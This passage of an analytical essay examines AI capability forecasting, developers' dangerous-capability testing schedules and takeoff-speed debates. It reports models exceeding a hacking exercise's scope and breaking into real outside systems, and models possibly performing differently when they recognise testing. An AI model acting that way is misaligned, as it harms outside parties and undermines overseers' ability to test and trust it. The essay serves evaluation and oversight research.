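Two out of four is a tiny sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 7% to 93%. Even that range assumes the cases are independent, but three of the four tests have the same designer. The rule also can't correct for tests missing from the table. A forgotten test that stayed at zero would not be there, so the true share is probably lower than these cases suggest.

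The table shows why a low starting score was weak evidence about the following year. Scores on all four tests started near zero, so the starting score doesn't distinguish the two tests where scores rose quickly from the two where they didn't. Designers of hard tests look for tasks that current models fail, which is partly why scores are near zero at launch.

The time taken to pass half also got shorter with each newer test, from about five years to just over five months. If the four times were in random order, the chance of such a steady decline would be 1 in 24. Part of the pattern may be an illusion, since a recent test on which progress is slow has not been out long enough to add a long time to the record. If the pattern is real, averaging over old tests understates how quickly AI models may pass half on a new one, just as counting early AI models understates a rising hazard.

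### What the steadier measures showed

Someone who distrusted single tests could have watched broader measures, such as METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times people on a range of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. A model's time horizon can therefore rise long before the model can complete the longest tasks.

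METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It was about an hour in March 2025. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that by November 2026 leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time had shortened to about 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

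Would this trend have led anyone to expect the jump on ARC-AGI-3? A rough calculation is possible. In early 2026 the best horizon was about 12 hours, by the figure in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, while Todd dates a horizon of three hours at 80% success to April. If success falls from 80% to 50% when tasks become four times longer, METR's type of curve makes the odds of success inversely proportional to task length:

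odds of success = time horizon / task length

Each doubling of the horizon then doubles the odds of success on any given task. Going from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds by 99, which takes 6.6 doublings. That rise took just over five months on ARC-AGI-3. If the test had behaved like METR's tasks, the rise would have taken about two years at the faster pace and almost four at the slower one.

Progress on ARC-AGI-2, a closely related test, would have been a better guide to this jump than the general trend. The best model's odds on ARC-AGI-2 doubled about every 1.6 months between May and December 2025. Extrapolating that rate to ARC-AGI-3 would have put it at 50% around February 2027, which is still too late, but only by five months.

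The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has also risen faster than before, but with nothing like a leap from zero to 100. Its record went from 169 for GPT-6 Astra to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and the trend since September 2024 has been about 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three of four broad measures, including this index and the time horizon, have sped up since 2023. The best fit for those three is a one-off jump when reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as fast.

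*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that found progress at Anthropic since October 2025 to be about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anyone following these numbers should have expected faster progress, but would have had little basis for predicting which tests would be solved or when.

### Pretraining loss

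Pretraining loss, which tracked exam scores in smaller models, was a worse warning sign in 2024 and 2025 and possibly a better one in 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss, measured as log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to that record. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months to November than in the three years before.

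Someone who tracked only pretraining loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. This happens after pretraining, so pretraining loss doesn't reflect it, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

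The steep fall from February 2026 came before the big rise on ARC-AGI-3 and the Navier–Stokes result, so it may have been a real warning sign. But its shape has other possible explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed gains then arrived together, so the fall may partly have been catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Without such predictions, even someone who forecast loss accurately could not tell which abilities would improve.

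The public couldn't have used this sign anyway, because OpenAI published the data only in November. Much of the evidence about Anthropic's progress is still secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The absence of visible warning signs should therefore change outsiders' beliefs less than insiders'.

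### How the forecasters did

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened. Superforecasters (people with the best record on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Three of Todd's own five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and the other two were much too slow. In August 2025 he expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the score was already 40% at the end of 2025.

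Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He had been unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged small numbers. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but it looks like almost nothing.

Low scores didn't mislead everyone, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. One prominent forecast, the scenario *AI 2027*, was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of their scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

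### Abrupt progress or coarse tests?

The jumps may mean that abilities arrived abruptly, or that they grew steadily but the tests were too coarse to show it.

The first reading fits December 2024 best. With o3, scores rose sharply on both ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath, two tests by different designers on different subjects, while pretraining loss barely changed. Earlier trends give little warning of a shock like a new training method. There may still have been an intermediate step, since the *ARC-AGI-2* paper lists OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1-pro at 23.3% on ARC-AGI-1.

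ARC-AGI-3 is harder to classify, because the official setup held the models back. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the setup threw away a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped older moves as the game went on. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. The model itself hadn't changed, so the official setup had made it look much further behind people than it was.

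That correction multiplies the odds by four. On the standard setup, the odds rose about 400-fold between May and September, so elicitation of this kind probably explains only a small part of the rise. The rest could still have been gradual, since the early scores climbed so regularly.

There is also evidence that performance changes abruptly within single games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes something close to an on-off pattern, in which a leading model that has grasped how a game works plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even in games they could solve. The average score over many games can rise smoothly even if each game flips from failure to success.

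Some fairly cheap experiments would help to separate the two readings. The most useful would be to rerun GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with the adapted setup. If they scored 20%, much of the ability was already there in the spring, but if they stayed near zero, the summer's gains were mostly real. Counting the levels each model completed, however slowly, would reveal any partial success that the efficiency score didn't reflect. Developers could also test saved checkpoints from between the releases, since the six models in the first table are too few to show the shape of the curve.

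A higher score usually means a better model, but equal steps in score are not necessarily equal steps in ability. Lewis (2026) raises this problem in *General capability*, and even complete data would not solve it. The same ARC-AGI-3 results look like a leap when plotted as percentages and a fairly straight climb when plotted as odds, and neither scale is the correct one. Anyone testing for abruptness should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

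On ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, the first listed score above 5% came on 9 July, and the first above 50% came eight weeks later, on 2 September. Putting the scores on a different scale would not change these dates.

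## Developers' tests for dangerous abilities and how often to run them

Under its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes an assessment of how dangerous its models are every three to six months. The climb in ARC-AGI-3 puzzle scores took only eight weeks. A dangerous ability that grew as fast could be missing from one assessment and fully developed before the next.

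### From a clean test to a decision

AI companies use null results to justify continuing to train and release models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes how this first worked. In 2023 Anthropic defined levels of capability, listed the safeguards each required, and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. As long as tests showed no sign of the next level, the company could keep training and releasing models with its existing safeguards.

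In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its fixed list of tests with a requirement to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, because it thought fixed tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. Anyone making such a case has to argue that a dangerous model would have done better on the tests, so the case depends on the detection probability.

Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do after a warning sign. In February 2026 it dropped its general promise to pause, and it now commits to delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors in developing a highly capable model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected to this change and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility.

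Null results still matter under the new policy. It recommends that developers make a strong case that their models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Early versions of this case may "rely heavily on capability limitations", meaning that the models are not yet able to commit such sabotage.

### Retesting rules, old and new

The early frameworks scheduled tests partly by effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled or researchers had made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's first policy set the interval at a fourfold increase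 or three months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks.

Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six in October 2024, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. Its 2026 policy has no compute multiple. Each Risk Report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

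These extra analyses are needed because new abilities appear between reports. Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026. In April it introduced Mythos Preview, the first language model that could automatically find large numbers of severe software flaws, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The February report was therefore out of date within about two months. But the extra analyses begin only after someone has concluded that a model is much more capable or risky, so they help little with an ability that nobody has noticed.

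### How spacing sets the weight of silence

Suppose that a developer tests at regular intervals of w, and that signs of an ability are visible only over a warning interval of r before it arrives. Measure both in doublings of effective compute. The tests are then evenly spaced points on a line, and the warning interval is a stretch of length r that is equally likely to start anywhere between two of them. If r is shorter than w, the stretch contains a test in a share r/w of its possible positions. If r is at least as long as w, it always contains one. Therefore:

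chance that a test falls in the warning interval = r/w, up to a maximum of 1

If warning signs are visible over one doubling of compute and the developer tests at each fourfold increase (two doublings), there is a 50% chance that a test takes place while the signs are visible. If such a test detects the signs 80% of the time, the chance of a warning is 40%. The table gives the chance of a warning for other warning intervals and for the compute spacings in the three companies' first frameworks, assuming that repeated tests miss the signs independently.

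| Signs visible over | Test at each doubling | Test at each fourfold increase | Test at each sixfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a doubling | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Half a doubling | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| One doubling | 80% | 40% | 31% |
| Two doublings | 96% | 80% | 62% |
| Three doublings | 99% | 88% | 83% |

If tests give no false alarms, the likelihood ratio of silence for the hypothesis that the ability will arrive before the next test is one minus the chance of a warning in the table. When that chance is 40%, silence lowers a 50% belief in the hypothesis to 38%. If warning signs last for two doublings and developers test at each doubling, silence lowers the belief to 4%. If the signs last for a quarter of a doubling and developers test at each sixfold increase, silence lowers it only to 48%. Even a perfect test would then lower it only to 47%, because nine times out of ten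 no test falls in the warning interval.

The real spacing can be wider than the rule suggests. A developer who uses ten times as much effective compute for each new model, and tests only finished models, has a w of 3.3 doublings. If warning signs were visible over one doubling, a test would fall within that period 30% of the time. Testing saved checkpoints during training would narrow the gap.

A calendar rule has a different problem, which is that w grows when progress speeds up. To explain what it means by a doubled rate of progress, Anthropic gives the example of effective compute growing 81-fold in a year instead of 9-fold. Here is what those illustrative rates would do to a warning interval of one doubling:

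| Time between tests | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth between tests | Chance that a test falls in the warning interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 9-fold | 1.7-fold | 100% |
| Six months | 9-fold | 3-fold | 63% |
| Three months | 81-fold | 3-fold | 63% |
| Six months | 81-fold | 9-fold | 32% |

The schedule therefore becomes less reliable just when AI starts to accelerate AI research, which is one of the dangers it is meant to catch. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR's time horizon. At that rate, the horizon more than triples in six months. A Risk Report can already be a month old when it comes out, so just before the next one is due, the horizon may be almost four times as long as when Anthropic made its assessment.

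### What makes a test miss

The 80% detection rate in these examples is invented, and real tests may do much worse. One cause is weak elicitation, whose effect can be measured in doublings of effective compute, like r and w. If better prompting makes a model perform as if it had been trained with twice the effective compute, people who use that prompting will reach the dangerous ability one doubling earlier than the testers expected, which shortens the warning interval by one doubling. If r and w were both two doublings, the chance that a test falls in the interval would drop from 100% to 50%.

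Tools added after testing have the same effect, without a new training run that would trigger a compute rule. The gap can be large, as OpenAI's change of setup for ARC-AGI-3 showed. Anthropic's first policy had testers spend 1% of compute on elicitation. In 2024 the company replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort of potential adversaries. The new requirement is harder to check but a better guide to what people could do with the model.

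A test with too few runs can also miss a warning sign. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran a hacking exercise with the model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a single run would have missed this behaviour 79% of the time, three runs 49% of the time and ten runs 10% of the time. The runs revealed misbehaviour rather than a new ability, but the same calculation applies to abilities.

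A test can record zero occurrences of an event that is known to be possible. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, programmed a software tool to fail at chosen rates to see how language models would explain the failures. At the three lowest rates, from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000, the tool never failed in the main experiment because there were too few trials.

Some searches miss things because they leave out the records that contain them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case.

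Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases, with no others as severe. This null result deserves more weight than the first because the scan caught every known case. But detecting four out of four cases is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47%, and Anthropic already knew about all four when it widened the search.

Models may also perform differently when they recognise that someone is testing them, which lowers detection by an amount that is hard to measure.

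Finally, tests become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score near the top. Models far from automating research and models close to it both pass, so the tests can no longer be used to distinguish them. Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

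### Safety margins

A safety margin is an alarm threshold set below the dangerous level, so that developers have time to react. Anthropic's first policy combined a sixfold buffer in effective compute with a test at each fourfold increase. In theory, at least one test must fall inside the buffer, because the buffer is larger than the gap between tests. In the worst case, the model enters the buffer just after a test, and the next test comes after effective compute has grown fourfold. Effective compute must then grow by another 50% before the model reaches the dangerous level.

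This guarantee assumes that r is at least 2.6 doublings, meaning that a model with a sixth of the effective compute already does something the test can detect. That may be true of an ability like multi-digit addition if the test gives partial credit. If performance stays flat until it jumps, a model six times below the threshold scores the same as one a hundred times below it, so test scores don't show the compute margin.

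A margin must also cover later improvements in tools and the time needed to build safeguards, as well as the gap between tests. Suppose that a developer tests at each fourfold increase in effective compute, that later tools add the equivalent of one doubling, and that new safeguards take three months to build, during which effective compute grows about 1.7-fold (ninefold a year). For the safeguards to be ready in time, signs must appear at about one-fourteenth of the effective compute at which the model becomes dangerous (4 × 2 × 1.7 ≈ 14), so a sixfold buffer would be too small.

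Anthropic gave up the fixed buffer in 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine its size. It instead asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the results. This is more honest than giving a precise number with little evidence to support it, but it leaves developers to judge r for their own models.

Margins expressed as test scores have the same weakness. If a score of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 had been dangerous, an alarm at 5% would have given eight weeks' notice, even though that margin looks very cautious. A developer testing every three months would have had about a 60% chance of running a test in those eight weeks, and one testing every six months about a 30% chance.

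When a developer says only that a model has not crossed a threshold, readers may not learn how close it came. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an example. Roughly, a model crosses it when AI progress is twice as fast as before and automation is the probable cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

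As with Fermi's pile, the measured value is more useful than a statement of whether it passed a threshold. A reader who knows only that the factor was below two cannot tell whether it was 1.97 or 1.2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both judgements can be true, because a model should cross an early warning threshold before it becomes dangerous. But if those models had crossed it, part of the safety margin between the threshold and danger was already gone.

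### METR's October review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) separately examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February and raised it to "low" after its models broke into outside systems, SiliconANGLE reports. The reviewers accepted the new rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

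They were much less impressed by the evidence that the models were aligned. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on the internal version of the report.

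The review in effect gives different weights to two null results. Anthropic had found no severe hidden misalignment, but if its methods might well have missed it, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Limited capabilities are easier to establish, because testers and staff can watch models fail at work they need done. This weighting seems right, but an argument from what models cannot do gets weaker with each more capable model, even if alignment tests still find nothing.

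Anthropic had relied on a similar argument a year earlier for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed that the risk was low, partly because of the models' limited capabilities. Anthropic argued that its conclusion would also hold for future models within a stated scope, but extending it this way is reasonable only while new models stay close in ability to the ones tested.

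Better access to a company's evidence would help outsiders, but it would not remove all the uncertainty. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put it together. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

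### The case for frequent partial tests

Developers can reply that a test can be worth running often even if it is not very sensitive. If five quick tests fall in the warning interval and each detects the sign 30% of the time, at least one will detect it 83% of the time, slightly more often than a single thorough test with an 80% detection rate. This holds only if each test's chance of missing the sign is independent of the others' results.

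The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's move from testing every three months to every six. If signs last less than three months, doubling the interval halves the chance that a test coincides with them, so each test must be twice as sensitive to keep the overall chance of detection the same. A team could do this by raising its detection rate from 30% to 60%, but not if the rate was already 60%, because it can't exceed 100%. If signs last six months, one thorough test that detects them 60% of the time is better than two quick tests at 30% each, which together detect them 51% of the time at best. The right choice depends on r, which nobody knows for the abilities that matter most.

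Anthropic publishes a system card with test results for each new model, and less frequent Risk Reports that it intends to be more thorough. Its staff also learn about new models by working with them. SiliconANGLE reports that they heavily use an unreleased system called Model 2. The company considers Model 2 noticeably better than Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview was.

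Staff who use a model in their everyday work are in effect testing it almost continuously, and a large gain in programming ability would be hard to miss. But staff who write software all day would rarely see signs that a model could design a pathogen. They also start using a model only after it exists, so they may not discover an ability until the model already has it.

In a June progress report, METR (2026) lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its grounds for judging AI capabilities, alongside open-ended tasks and public information about real-world performance. Such absences are most informative about abilities that many people are trying to use and would talk about if they succeeded.

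Developers could base the choice of interval on better evidence by measuring r for abilities that models already have. For example, Anthropic could apply its best current methods to saved models from before Mythos Preview and find out how much earlier those methods would have revealed the skill at finding software flaws. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning forecasts, which worked 0.9 to 2.1 doublings ahead, provide some comparable figures for harmless tasks. Tests at each fourfold increase would fall within the shortest of those warning periods 46% of the time and within the longest every time.

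## The dispute over whether trouble would have shown itself by now

How far in advance signs of an ability appear also matters to an older argument about AI. Some people think serious trouble would have shown itself by now, or will do so early enough for people to respond, so they find the absence of warning signs reassuring. Others expect no clear warning, so its absence hardly reassures them.

### Smoke without an alarm

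In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued against waiting for a sign. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that was filling with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded 10% of the time.

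Yudkowsky thinks people fail to act on signs of danger because they are afraid of looking foolish. A ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. People still leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving doesn't look foolish. Yudkowsky thinks there may well be signs of AGI, but that none will be clear enough to work as an alarm. For example, he took the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign that general learning methods would go further than expected, but others could say that Go had turned out to be easy, as chess had.

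The essay also argues for discounting quiet periods, because someone who cannot see how to build a technology feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before his team achieved one in Chicago. Suppose, for illustration, that experts call a technology decades away 90% of the time when it is within five years, and 99% of the time when it is further off. Hearing them say so should lower a 30% estimate of the chance that it is within five years to only 28%.

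Wright's and Fermi's forecasts can't show how often experts miss what is coming, because people remember these forecasts for being so wrong. Yudkowsky grants that many others who said "fifty years" were right, and that Fermi had changed his mind by the last few months, when he could see how to build the pile. The lack of warning signs was uninformative mainly for people outside the project.

Yudkowsky predicted that people would still be arguing about the signs shortly before AGI arrived. Forecasters in late 2026 have seen AI solve famous mathematical problems, yet their estimates of when AGI will arrive still differ by more than a decade. That fits his prediction, but they would probably also disagree if AGI were still far off.

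### Planets before telescopes

A claim can also be true without predicting any evidence that people could have found yet. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the related point in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026) that inconclusive evidence is a problem with the evidence, not with the idea. He was replying to a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and found its extreme pessimism unwarranted.

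In the discussion that followed, a defender of this remark offered an analogy. Suppose someone living before telescopes had said that the planets were other worlds and that several had moons. People would have lacked good evidence for this whether or not it was true, so the lack of evidence didn't count against the claim. A sceptic could still have called the claim improbable, but the honest reason would have been a low prior probability.

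That is correct, but it helps the claim less than it may seem to. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a 1% belief at 1%. A critic said that anyone who had believed in the moons would merely have been lucky. The critic also argued that a leading expert's book should contain the best available evidence, so an unconvincing book counts against its thesis. This is right to the extent that there was evidence to find. Once people had telescopes, seeing no moons near any planet would have counted heavily against their existence.

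The defender accepted this and agreed that a theory would be in trouble if it had predicted that all models of Claude's size would be obviously vicious. So only some claims about AI are like the moons. Nobody can yet examine the aims of a superintelligence, but researchers can check whether present training methods produce models with aims that nobody intended.

Bentham's Bulldog expects a visible warning. He estimates a 2.6% risk of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI by multiplying the chances that each of five safeguards fails. One safeguard is that a misaligned AI would probably try something terrible before it was capable of succeeding, and that people would then shut it down. He gives this a 60% chance of saving us if the earlier safeguards have failed. Without this safeguard, his estimate would be 6.5%.

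### The case for gradual takeoff

The best argument for expecting warning signs comes from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). Christiano reasons that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a great deal. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes Christiano's resulting forecast that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

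A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which the world economy has never come close to. Anyone certain of Christiano's forecast could therefore rule out a one-year doubling for now. But Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a 1 in 3 chance, so the absence of a four-year doubling is only partly reassuring. Its likelihood ratio can't go below a third, even if every gradual takeoff would be obvious. If he thought there was a 10% chance of output doubling next year, seeing no four-year doubling beforehand would rule out the gradual two thirds of that 10%, but the probability would fall only to 3.6%.

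In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed mainly about how much early versions would do, and less about whether they would exist. Yudkowsky pointed out that an hour before the Chicago pile went critical, it was almost critical but produced no useful power, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes didn't fly under power, even slowly. He also expects regulation to keep moderately capable AI from having much effect on the economy, so growth would look ordinary until a far more capable AI got around the obstacles.

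Fermi's nuclear pile supports Yudkowsky's view that a technology may have no economic effect before it crosses a threshold. It doesn't support the view that there may be no warning, because Fermi's foil readings showed where the threshold was before the pile reached it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about evolution. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so there was room for a small change to improve those abilities greatly, whereas AI companies are trying to make their products useful and should find such improvements as they go. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce a very general ability.

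Recent events fit poorly with the economic version of Christiano's forecast. AI solved famous problems in 2026 without any four-year doubling of world output, and Christiano now gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If output began doubling yearly soon after superintelligence arrived, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first. AI's abilities may still have grown gradually while their economic effects lagged, in which case growth in world output was the wrong warning sign to look for.

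### Ten large jumps in past technology

Christiano's argument also appeals to history, since most technologies seem to improve smoothly. AI Impacts investigated how often they don't. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of how it measures a jump in progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and has now reached 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so it counts as a 95-year jump.

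AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, and examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. It counted 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to at least a hundred. Many of the 88 came in short or noisy records, where a departure from the trend means little. The researchers judged that 20 jumps clearly broke with the earlier trend, and that 14 of those, produced by ten events, were worth at least a hundred years.

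Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the events and suggests what may have been behind them.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
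| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | New cable after the first failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Built to frighten a distant city |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | About 350 | Planes gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | New theory of bridge design |
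| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New physics, with a critical mass |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | The range required a very high speed |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 | New class of materials |

The sizes of the jumps depend on the curve chosen for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* is 400 years ahead of an exponential curve, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one that fits the earlier ships better. Four of the ten events concern speed across the Atlantic, so the list is less varied than its length suggests.

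One pattern supports Christiano's claim that progress is smoother on whatever people are trying hardest to improve. The 16 trends about features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Features that are not the main point of a product jumped more than measures of its overall performance. This gives less reassurance about dangerous abilities, because developers often produce them as side effects of making models generally useful.

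Grace also found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be a warning sign of faster progress, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

### From past jumps to a prior

The study offers several possible priors for large, clear jumps:

| What one counts | Figure |
|---|---|
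| Trends with at least one such jump | 32% |
| Chance of one per trend per year | 0.1% |
| New data points that were such jumps | 1.4% |
| Share of all progress that came in such jumps | 14% |

The last figure suits the question best. If a dangerous level of ability is equally likely to lie anywhere along a trend, progress has a 14% chance of passing it in a large jump. The yearly figure gives only a 1% chance of a jump within ten years, but it includes long periods when little happened.

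AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps, so it treats its figures as rough upper bounds. Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors weren't looking for jumps, and judged that 12 had a big one. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8% of the 50. In the comments, a member of the AI Impacts project noted that the study had covered seven of the technologies Sempere rated as plausibly having big jumps, and had found a large, clear jump in three. Using that ratio instead of a third gives about 10%.

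So choosing suspicious trends may have raised the 32% figure three- or fourfold. If it inflated the 14% share of progress equally, the corrected share is about 4%. These corrections are rough, because Sempere's judgements came mostly from reading Wikipedia articles.

AI may also fit this reference class poorly because, unlike a bridge, it already helps to design its successors. Sempere raised his estimate for AI from 10% to 30%, but admitted that he had no principled method for this. Tripling 4% in the same way would bring it back to about 12%. Grace reports no substantial jumps in the study's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, but two trends are very little evidence.

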